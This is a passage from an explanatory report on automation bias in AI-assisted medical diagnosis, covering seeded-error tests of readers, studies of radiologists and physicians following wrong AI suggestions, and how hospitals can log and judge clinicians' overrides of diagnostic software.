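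The University of York guidance also describes an "uncertainty marker". The pump determines with 70% confidence that the patient needs a different insulin scale, begins the change and activates the marker to alert the clinician. Acting before a person has looked suits a pump that must keep running, but there is less reason for a diagnostic program to do so because it can usually wait.

A marker may make readers less careful with the cases that it leaves unmarked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes 100 errors and that readers catch half of them. The manufacturer then adds a marker that appears on 40 of the errors, and readers catch 80% of those, missing eight. If they catch a share *c* of the 60 unmarked errors, the total they miss is

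8 + 60(1 − *c*)

This is below the original 50 only if *c* is above 30%. If readers take the absence of a marker to mean that nothing is wrong, and catch only a fifth of the unmarked errors, they miss 56 and the marker does harm. The danger is greatest when software gives a wrong result with high confidence, as S-Detect did when it gave inflamed tissue the highest suspicion score.

It is still unclear whether showing confidence improves decisions. DiagLink gave correct diagnoses an average likelihood of 67 out of 100 and incorrect ones 36, and physicians' trust followed the same pattern, at 81 and 30. But each patient's list contained three diagnoses, and a physician who trusted the top of the list more than the bottom would have produced a similar pattern. A better test would compare correct and incorrect first-place diagnoses. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment could not measure the effect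 of showing scores either, because every reader eventually saw them.

### Checking a history that a language model has taken

When a language model interviews the patient, the physician has to check whether the history is accurate and complete, and whether the proposed diagnosis follows from it. A well-reasoned diagnosis can look convincing even if the history is wrong or incomplete.

In the version of AMIE that Vedadi and colleagues tested, the model took the history but was not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or advice. It then drafted a message to the patient and a note with the four parts doctors commonly use: what the patient reported, measurements, the assessment and the plan. The physician's screen showed the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician could edit the note and message, then either approve the message or ask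 for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 written scenarios, and 20 experienced primary care physicians reviewed the draft messages without knowing whether AMIE or a clinician had taken the history. They approved the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of AMIE's cases. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7%, so the physicians probably approved some messages based on a wrong diagnosis.

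Independent physicians judged that their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. If improvement and harm were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different ideas of what a note is for, since some edits served billing or later care. The editing physicians reliably corrected details that AMIE had made up, so they seem to have been better at checking the note against the conversation than at improving the reasoning.

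That check cannot show which questions AMIE failed to ask. Each scenario had ten "red flag" symptoms of a possible serious condition, and AMIE covered 64% of them on average, more than either group of clinicians in the study. Even a good clinician would not ask about all ten, but a reviewer reading a fluent history may not notice that an important question is missing. The screen could list the important questions that the model did not ask and let the physician send them to the patient. AMIE's reviewers complained that they had no direct way to contact the patient, whereas DiagLink's physicians could continue the conversation.

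Reviewing took about 60% of the time physicians in an earlier study had needed for a full text consultation, and the reviewers found it demanding. AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians', probably because they were longer. DiagLink seemed to save more time, with an average of 7.8 minutes compared with 18.6 for physicians who used a simpler system. Those physicians also had to interview the patient themselves, so most of the saving may have come from automatic history-taking rather than the design of the review screen.

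The Boston study is the only one of the three with real patients. One hundred adults with appointments for urgent but non-emergency problems typed their history to AMIE up to five days before the visit. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. No physician had to stop one, although with only 100 conversations the true rate of necessary stops could be as high as 3%. One supervisor had to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole conversation, so it is practical for a trial but not for a clinic that wants to save time.

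The patient's own physician received the conversation and a summary before the visit. In 16 of 60 survey responses (27%), the physician had not had a chance to read either. There was no response for the other 38 visits, so the share of physicians who read the material could be from 45% to 84%. A clinic that counts this review as a safety control should set aside time for it and record whether it takes place. Patients may also assume that their doctor has read what they typed, and not repeat it during the visit.

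### Choices, evidence and time

| Choice | Best evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Show the result with the image | Fogliato and colleagues: readers followed right and wrong flags more often | No clear difference from showing it later |
| Show it after the reader's own judgement | Fogliato and colleagues: readers changed about 5% of answers that differed from the software's. Cırıl and colleagues: 62% of missed subtle cases led to a CT order, but every alert was correct | Two minutes per consultation in DiagLink; none detected for X-rays; extra CT scans |
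| Flag findings above a cut-off | Fogliato and colleagues: the flag added about 13 points to the share of borderline findings that readers marked | Not measured |
| Show a confidence score | No comparison with and without the score | Not measured |
| List three diagnoses instead of one | Brodeur and colleagues: the list included the final diagnosis in 73 of 98 cases, compared with 55 for the first entry alone | Not measured; each entry needs thought and perhaps a test |
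| Add an explanation | Chen and colleagues: only three of 68 studies tested explanations with users | Not measured separately; longer notes took slightly longer to review |
| Replace a doubtful result with a handover | University of York guidance, without a trial in diagnosis | A rescan or a specialist's time |
| Have a physician review the model's history and diagnosis | Vedadi and colleagues: physicians corrected invented details but seldom improved the diagnosis; patients were actors | About 60% of a text consultation |
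| Send the physician a summary before the visit | Brodeur and colleagues: 27% of survey responses said the physician had not read it; patients were real | Reading time not measured |

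## Testing for automation bias

How the screen presents a result affects how often readers follow it. To find out whether readers follow wrong results, a team has to show them some. In a seeded-error test, the team places wrong results among correct ones and counts how often readers accept each kind.

### A seeded-error test, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to test 12 readers who will use a thyroid program. It collects stored examinations of 60 malignant and 60 benign nodules, with each diagnosis confirmed by surgery, biopsy or long follow-up. It should leave out nodules so typical that nobody would believe a wrong result from the program, because including them would make the readers seem more vigilant than they are.

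Each reader diagnoses all 120 nodules without the software. At least four weeks later, the reader diagnoses them again in a different order, with the software's result beside most of them.

| Result shown at the second reading | Malignant nodules | Benign nodules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

A wrong result on a malignant nodule is false reassurance, and on a benign nodule it is a false alarm. The test needs both because readers may reject one more readily than the other. The first reading shows which mistakes readers make without the software. The 20 nodules with no software result at the second reading show how much readers change their answers just from looking again.

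Some nodules are harder to read than others, so the hospital divides the readers into six pairs and rotates which results each pair sees. For each nodule, one pair sees a wrong result, another sees no result and the other four see a correct result. Together, the 12 readers produce 120 readings with false reassurance and 120 with a false alarm.

A seeded result has to look real, so if the program normally shows a score, an outline and a list of features, the hospital must supply versions that fit the wrong label. It should also include some of the program's own mistakes and analyse them separately, because readers may also find the nodules in those cases difficult.

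Readers should know what they would know in the clinic, including that the software makes mistakes. The hospital should not tell them how many results are wrong, because a reader who expects 20 errors will keep looking for all 20. Readers can agree beforehand to a study that withholds some details, and the hospital should tell them afterwards which results it changed. The session should start with several correct results so that readers have some reason to trust the software. The hospital should use only stored cases, since a wrong result added to a current patient's examination could end up in the patient's record.

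For each nodule, the reader records a diagnosis and a level of confidence. If readers answer in free text, the graders should not know which results each reader saw. The protocol of *Trust or Verify?*, a trial of physicians using a language model, includes this safeguard.

The hospital should then report correct and wrong results separately. The figures below are invented.

| Nodule and result shown | Correct at first reading | Correct at second reading | Change in points | Change beyond a second look |
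|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malignant, correct result | 75% | 87% | +12 | +10 |
| Malignant, wrong result | 75% | 52% | −23 | −25 |
| Malignant, no result | 75% | 77% | +2 | |
| Benign, correct result | 70% | 80% | +10 | +9 |
| Benign, wrong result | 70% | 58% | −12 | −13 |
| Benign, no result | 70% | 71% | +1 | |

On the nodules with a result, overall accuracy rises from 72.5% to 77.8%. This figure alone does not show that, of every 100 cancers the software called benign, readers missed 23 more than they had on their own. The hospital should also count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right, because a net fall of 23 points could mean that 23 answers in 100 got worse and none improved, or that 30 got worse and seven improved.

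### The 2023 mammography experiment

The study usually cited for automation bias in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), included no unaided readings. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion on which 1 means nothing abnormal and 5 means cancer is highly likely. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

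| Radiologists | Average experience with mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and experience levels come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, which also reports that the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

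The experiment provides good evidence that radiologists at every level followed the suggestions. It does not show how much harm the wrong ones did, because the researchers did not compare these readings with readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. If *u* is the radiologists' accuracy on their own, *g* the gain from a right suggestion and *l* the loss from a wrong one, then the gap between the two columns is

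(*u* + *g*) − (*u* − *l*) = *g* + *l*

Even this assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were as easy to grade as the other 28. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists could be due mostly to harm from wrong suggestions or mostly to the lack of help from right ones.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what *u* might be. In it, radiology residents working alone chose the same category as a panel of experts in 46.6% of readings. If the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment would have done equally well alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 27 points and right ones raised it by 33. Since 70% of the last 40 suggestions were right, their overall accuracy would have been 61.7%, about 15 points better than without the system. This is only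 an illustration, because the two studies used different mammograms and readers, but it shows that the best-known evidence of automation bias is compatible with an overall benefit.

### Wrong results compared with unaided readings

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) measured *g* and *l* separately in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, and gave each person three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. The participants first said whether they saw an abnormality in each image. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the software, and finally its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The software was deliberately mediocre, and had performed well on its test images but poorly on these.

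After all the feedback, participants were correct in 62.6% of cases when the software was right and 57.5% when it was wrong. This five-point gap understates the software's influence, because the examinations it misread happened to be the ones people found easier. Participants' unaided accuracy had been 49.2% on the examinations the software read correctly and 62.3% on those it misread. The software therefore raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong.

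Two other studies, both of scans that specialists read, also include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless variations in the arteries. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without prompts. Some of the examinations showed cancers that the software had failed to mark. The table shows how readers in all three studies did when the software was wrong.

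| Software's mistake | Readers | Correct alone | Correct with the wrong result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Failed to mark a breast cancer | Screening readers | 71% | 39% |
| Gave the wrong diagnosis on a bone X-ray | Students | 59.0% | 49.4% |
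| | Qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% |

For the brain scans, "correct" means that the reader rated the scan as unremarkable. The breast-screening figures are medians.

The loss ranges from nothing to 40 points, so a hospital can't use a figure from another task. Each row for the brain scans contains only 30 readings, and the breast-screening study had only ten readers. The breast-screening result is still worrying because it concerns omission errors by people who read mammograms for a living. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked less often and for less time at the cancers the software had missed. They had examined that part of the image less closely, rather than seeing the cancer and deciding to trust the software.

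### Autism records, mammography residents and language models

A high rate of agreement with wrong results can come from very few decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reads a child's medical record, underlines behaviours that match the criteria for autism and suggests whether the child has it. Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed four real records, two with the program and two without. The researchers chose eight records, two of which the program had misjudged, rather than inventing errors.

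Clinicians were correct in 28 of 42 decisions (66.7%) without the program and 24 of 42 (57.1%) with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the program was wrong, clinicians still in training were correct in none of four decisions, and those who had finished training were correct in four of six (66.7%). With only four decisions, the trainees' true rate could still be as high as 60%.

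Leroy and colleagues conclude that the program can help inexperienced clinicians, but their data provide little support for this. Trainees were correct in 11 of 16 decisions (69%) when the program was right and in 13 of 20 (65%) without it. One case may suggest automation bias. The researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in a child's record stating that the child had autism. The program suggested otherwise, and four of the six clinicians who used it reached the wrong decision. But so did three of the six who had only the record, so carelessness may explain many of these errors.

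Cîrlig and colleagues had far more data but no seeded errors. Ten residents graded 223 breasts without AI, then four weeks later saw their answers again alongside the software's findings. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings, moving closer to the experts' answer in 131 and further from it in 80.

The software affected residents' confidence more than their answers. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings the resident's confidence changed while the category stayed the same, and in 271 of those the resident's stated reason was trusting the AI over their initial judgement. This trust is surprising because the software had analysed only the ordinary mammogram, whereas the residents also had tomosynthesis, a set of thin image slices through the breast. A reader who grows more certain of a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague, so a seeded-error test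 should record confidence as well as the diagnosis.

Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't confirm automation bias. Nobody repeated the reading without AI, so some of the changes may be due to a second look. Seeing their first answers may also have made the residents reluctant to change them.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that they recruited physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and let them decide whether to consult the model. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 44 physicians took part, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other received suggestions in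 which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases.

The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the errors caused the difference, and the effect appeared even though using the model was optional. But both groups had advice, so on the three altered cases the difference is again *g* + *l*. A third group working without the model would have shown how much of that difference was harm.

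### When the help outweighs the harm

Suppose that the software is right in a share *a* of cases. Across all cases, it changes the readers' accuracy by

*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

This is positive when

*a* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

For all participants in the radiography study, *g* is 13.4 points and *l* is 4.8, so the software helps if it is right more than 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). The threshold is 23% for qualified radiographers (*g* = 14.7, *l* = 4.3) and 42% for students (*g* = 13.0, *l* = 9.6).

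Rainey and colleagues write that the software was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, but their statistical comparisons imply 13, or 62%. With 13, the formula predicts overall gains of 4.4 points for students and 7.5 for radiographers, exactly the gains they reported. The software was well above break-even for both groups, which explains how a poor program could improve accuracy.

A program may need to be right more than a quarter of the time with other readers, because these participants were close to guessing on their own and so had a lot to gain. Readers who are already correct in 95% of the cases that the software gets right can gain at most five percentage points in those cases. If they also lose 4.8 points when it is wrong, the software must be right at least 49% of the time for them to break even.

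The study also had no second reading without AI. Participants gave their first answers one image at a time and their final answer after seeing all the images in the examination. If this second look alone added three points, the true gain would be 10.4 and the true loss 7.8, and the break-even point would rise from 26% to 43%. The test for the thyroid program therefore includes some nodules with no AI result.

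The formula treats every wrong diagnosis alike, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that the decisions the software spoils are mostly missed abnormalities, that the ones it corrects are mostly false alarms, and that a missed abnormality is *k* times as serious. The software then helps only if

*a* > *kl* ÷ (*g* + *kl*)

| How much worse a missed abnormality is | All participants | Students | Qualified radiographers |
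|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equally bad | 26% | 42% | 23% |
| 5 times as bad | 64% | 79% | 59% |
| 10 times as bad | 78% | 88% | 75% |

At five times as bad, software that is right 62% of the time would still help the radiographers but would harm the students.

This is a pessimistic calculation, because some of the decisions that software corrects are themselves missed abnormalities. A hospital with results like those in the invented thyroid table can do better by calculating the effect separately for patients with and without the disease. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the change is

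malignant nodules: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 25 = +6.5 points

benign nodules: 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 13 = +4.6 points

Both results are positive, so the software helps regardless of the relative harm of the two errors. The hospital has to weigh those harms only when one result is positive and the other negative.

That is what happened to the students in the radiography study. The feedback lowered their accuracy by 3.4 points on examinations with an abnormality and raised it by 10.1 on those without. Nine of the 21 examinations had an abnormality. The benefit and harm are therefore equal when

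*k* = (12 × 10.1) ÷ (9 × 3.4) = 4.0

If missing an abnormality is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, the students did worse with the software, even though their overall accuracy improved. In a clinic where only 5% of examinations are abnormal, the same changes would leave them worse off only if a miss were more than 56 times as bad, because there are many more healthy patients to spare a false alarm. The qualified radiographers improved on both kinds of examination, by 16.4 and 0.7 points, so they did better with the software however the two errors are weighted.

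The same reasoning applies to breast screening. In the eye-tracking study, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers the software missed. To make up for this, their sensitivity on the marked cancers has to rise by at least 3.6 points if the program marks 90% of cancers, and by at least eight points if it marks 80%.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Almost every test uses far more wrong results than a good program would produce. In the 2023 experiment, the results were wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms, and the physicians who received altered advice from the language model got wrong advice in half of their cases. Researchers do this because rare errors take a long time to study. Seeing 100 errors takes 500 readings if 20% of results are wrong, but 5,000 if 2% are.

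A high error rate in a test exaggerates how many wrong results readers will accept in a working day, because there are more to accept. But it may also make readers better at catching each one, since having just seen several mistakes gives them reason to look for another. In the radiography study, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, after only three examinations each.

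Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 results in a test are wrong, and readers catch 70% of these errors and accept the other 90. In the clinic, only 30 of 1,000 results are wrong, but the readers have relaxed and catch only 40%, so they accept 18. Readers accept five times as many errors in the test as in the clinic, but a hospital that applied the test's 70% catch rate to its own 30 errors would expect them to accept nine, half the true number.

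The mix of patients has a similar effect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how radiologists respond to a high share of cancers, using screening mammograms from women of whom half had the disease. Ordinary screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women. A reader who has learned during the test that half the cases are cancers has good reason to doubt a reassuring result, but the same doubt would be exhausting in a screening clinic.

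The lack of real patients affects readers in ways that are harder to predict. Some will take less care when nothing depends on the answer. In the radiography study, 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone, which is unsuitable for diagnosing fractures. Others will take more care because they know someone is marking their work. The 2023 experiment also used an invented system with invented mistakes, and real mistakes may be more or less convincing.

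A hospital can reduce these problems by following the short test with a longer one. For example, 20 readers could each read 250 stored cases, including five with wrong computer results, a few at a time among their other work over several weeks. This would give 100 readings with computer errors, at an error rate of 2%. If readers catch a much smaller share of the errors than they did in the short test, the hospital should rely on the lower figure. It should also compare how often readers catch the first errors in each session and the later ones, since a rising catch rate suggests that they have noticed the test.

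Only a trial with real patients can measure the overall effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is consistent with the eye-tracking study, because readers may overlook more of the cancers that the software misses and still find more cancers in total. A hospital still needs the seeded errors to find out which patients its readers are failing, because an average of this kind doesn't show that.

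### Experience, training and warnings

Experience seems to protect readers, though not completely. In the brain-scan study, false marks had no measurable effect on the very experienced readers. But in the 2023 experiment, radiologists averaging nearly 11 years' experience were correct less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They resisted overly pessimistic suggestions better than the inexperienced group did, averaging 1.2 compared with 4.0 on a measure of how far such suggestions pulled readers from the correct category.

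In the radiography study, experienced readers did not lose the software's benefits by ignoring it. Qualified radiographers said that its diagnosis had changed their minds in 19.3% of cases, compared with 32.7% for students. Yet their accuracy rose slightly more than the students' when the software was right and fell less than half as much when it was wrong. They seem to have been better at judging when to follow it, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, so this needs confirmation.

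A hospital can have an experienced colleague review the cases in which a junior reader changed an answer to agree with the software. This would catch switches like the students', but not the cancers that a reader never looked at. A hospital can't solve the problem by restricting the software to its most experienced staff, because it often buys the software to support everyone else.

Researchers recommend training more readily than any other remedy, but they have tested it the least. Leroy and colleagues call for it, although their study did not include any. The physicians in the language-model trial had completed 20 hours of training and were still misled. They might have done even worse without it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. To find out whether the training helps, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to receive it or not, and then give both groups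 a mixture of right and wrong advice.

General lessons on how AI works may also address the wrong problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert. If the difficulty lies in judging advice, readers probably need practice at judging it. Rainey and colleagues suggest showing users cases that the software gets wrong, and point out that a manufacturer's demonstrations may not include any. The seeded-error test could provide this practice if the hospital reviews the results with each reader and repeats the test later with new cases. It is unknown whether any improvement would last.

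Warnings are cheaper but can easily do more harm than good. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, note that medical professionals are especially prone to follow incorrect suggestions when they are inclined to rely on them. A general warning to be sceptical is meant to counter this, but it doesn't help readers tell right results from wrong ones, so they may reject more of both. If the software is right 90% of the time and there are only two possible diagnoses, a warning that makes readers reject one more of every 100 correct results must also make them reject nine more of every 100 wrong results to preserve overall accuracy.

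A warning about the particular case is more likely to work. In a report by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Sheikh, Alizai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training and worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registry entry for the trial, describes the warning as a reminder of baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

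The usefulness of a signal like this depends on how accurately the software estimates its own reliability. In the radiography study, the software missed an abnormality on one examination while reporting 99.3% confidence. A colour code would have marked that result as safe. A test of such a warning should therefore include some seeded errors shown with high confidence.

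## Recording and judging overrides

A hospital running a seeded-error test knows which results are wrong because it planted the errors. In daily work, it learns this months or years later, if at all, and has to rely on what staff recorded at the time. Many hospitals could easily count how often clinicians override the software, but they cannot determine from that count alone whether the overrides helped patients.

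### What the log has to contain

A useful log has five items for each case.

| Item | What the hospital can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Clinician's judgement before seeing the result | Whether a clinician who agreed with the software had changed their mind |
| Software's output | Whether the final decision was an override |
| Final decision | Whether the disagreement affected the patient |
| Clinician's reason | Whether the software, the scan or the clinician needs attention |
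| Diagnosis confirmed later | Whether the override was right |

If the software's result appears together with the image, nobody knows what the clinician would have decided alone. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT, explains that researchers include an initial human decision because the agreement rate alone does not separate people who took the advice from those who had already reached the same answer. In Copenhagen, Edström and colleagues could identify the 11 changed biopsy decisions only because the operators had scored each nodule before running S-Detect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that recording the first judgement lets researchers compare the actual decisions with the best ones possible from the person's and the software's combined information.

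The experiment with veterinary radiologists suggested that asking readers for a first answer also changes how they use the software. A clinic that prefers to show results at once could ask for a first answer in a random tenth of cases.

The record of the software's output should include the software version, the region marked and whether the clinician saw the result. The version matters because products change quickly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software in the study went through ten updates in under two years, three of which replaced the AI models. The region matters because a clinician and a program can both report "malignant" but for different nodules.

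Recording the reasons for overrides is useful when different reasons lead to different remedies. If clinicians often write "unchanged since the last scan", the manufacturer could give the software access to earlier scans. If they write "outline includes neighbouring tissue", the operators may need help. A short list of reasons with space for a comment is probably enough, since a busy clinician will click through a long one without reading it.

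The confirmed diagnosis is the hardest item to obtain because the override affects who gets a biopsy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) lists this problem, called partial verification, among the biases that thyroid research has to address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians override the software 100 times. In 40 cases they order a biopsy although the software called the nodule benign, and eight of these nodules are malignant. In the other 60 they cancel a biopsy that the software's result would have justified, and 57 of these nodules are benign. The clinicians were right in 65 of the 100 cases, but a hospital that counts only biopsied nodules will find that they were right in eight of 40, or 20%.

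The length of follow-up can also change how an override is judged. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes van Winkel and colleagues, who point out that a software alarm first counted as false may prove relevant when a cancer appears later. The hospital should therefore record when follow-up ended as well as what it found.

### Two sites with the same override rate

Suppose two sites each have 1,000 cases with a yes-or-no answer. At each site, the software is right in 900 cases and clinicians override it 90 times.

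| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software right | 900 | 900 |
| Overrides | 90 | 90 |
| Overrides that were right | 40 | 85 |
| Overrides that were wrong | 50 | 5 |
| Final decision right | 890 | 980 |

Each right override corrects an error and each wrong one creates an error, so

site A: 900 + 40 − 50 = 890, or 89%

site B: 900 + 85 − 5 = 980, or 98%

Both sites have an override rate of 9%, but site A would have done slightly better by accepting every result, while site B removed most of the software's errors. At that rate, final accuracy could be anywhere from 81%, if every override were wrong, to 99%, if every one were right. A manager therefore cannot ensure a particular level of accuracy by setting a target for the override rate.

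Site A should not abolish overrides on this evidence alone. If its clinicians' overrides were as likely to be right as wrong, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 50 about a third of the time. The hospital also needs to count missed cancers and false alarms separately. If all five wrong overrides at site B dismissed cancers, and all 85 right ones cancelled false alarms, the site spared 17 patients a false alarm for each cancer it missed. Most people would want to weigh that trade-off before calling the 98% a good result.

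The sum also works only when there are two possible answers. When a program chooses among several diagnoses, a clinician can correctly reject its answer and then choose another wrong one.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

If the log includes clinicians' first judgements, the hospital can find out how they respond when the software disagrees with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, describes two measures for this from work by Schemmer and colleagues.

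Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who is wrong at first changes to the right answer when the software is right.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, counting only cases where the person was right at first and the software was wrong.

Suppose that the clinicians at both sites were right in 850 cases before they saw the software's result.

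| First judgement | Software | Cases | Final decision right at A | Final decision right at B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 90 | 135 |
| Right | Wrong | 90 | 40 | 85 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 890 | 980 |

The measures are then

site A: RAIR = 90 ÷ 140 = 64%, RSR = 40 ÷ 90 = 44%

site B: RAIR = 135 ÷ 140 = 96%, RSR = 85 ÷ 90 = 94%

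Clinicians at site A abandoned more than half of the correct answers that the software contradicted, and kept more than a third of the wrong answers that it could have corrected. As with general warnings, telling them to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would improve one figure and worsen the other.

The first judgements also explain how two people could describe site A in opposite ways and both be right. The software raised the clinicians' accuracy from 85% to 89%, so a manufacturer could say that it helped them, but it would have scored 90% alone, so a critic could say that they lowered its accuracy.

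A hospital has to report both measures, because someone who always follows the software scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a non-medical study, found a milder version of this pattern. People whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only the features behind the advice, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A single combined score can hide the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

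Neither RAIR nor RSR covers the ten cases in which the clinician and the software were both wrong. Their answers matched in those cases, so nothing in the log would prompt a review until a patient returned with symptoms.

### A prompt in German breast screening

The PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues recorded how radiologists responded to a program's warnings in routine care. In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. At 12 sites, radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara MG, a program that tagged the mammograms it rated least suspicious as "normal". If a radiologist judged one of the mammograms it rated most suspicious to be unsuspicious, the program's "safety net" marked the region and prompted the radiologist to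 reconsider.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---:|
| Software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious and saw the prompt | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 |
| Woman had a recall | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

The prompt appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and radiologists accepted 48% of prompts. About half of the accepted prompts led to a recall, and 38% of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group. These recalls found 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women. The estimated detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it, so the prompt could account for most of the gain. However, 61 of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts,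 and some of these might never have caused harm.

The published results are good evidence that a second look at the right moment finds cancers, but they don't show whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 prompts. If 2% of those women had cancer, the radiologists dismissed about 23 cancers, and if 10% did, about 116. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out how many had cancer through two to three years of follow-up.

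Some radiologists also bypassed the software in a way that a count of rejected prompts would miss. They read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the Vara viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. The software still rated 3,140 mammograms highly suspicious among the 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it, but no prompt appeared. The researchers had to adjust their statistical analysis for this selection. A hospital log should likewise include the cases in which staff bypassed the software.

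### Cancers that readers dismissed

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) describes another screening trial, in which two radiologists and the software independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a consensus panel discussed it, so the software could send a case to the panel by itself.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
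|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Both radiologists but not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the software, although recalls prompted by the software alone found cancer far more often. When both radiologists were suspicious and the software was not, the panel recalled 40 women for each cancer it found. The panel seems to have given too much weight to agreement between radiologists.

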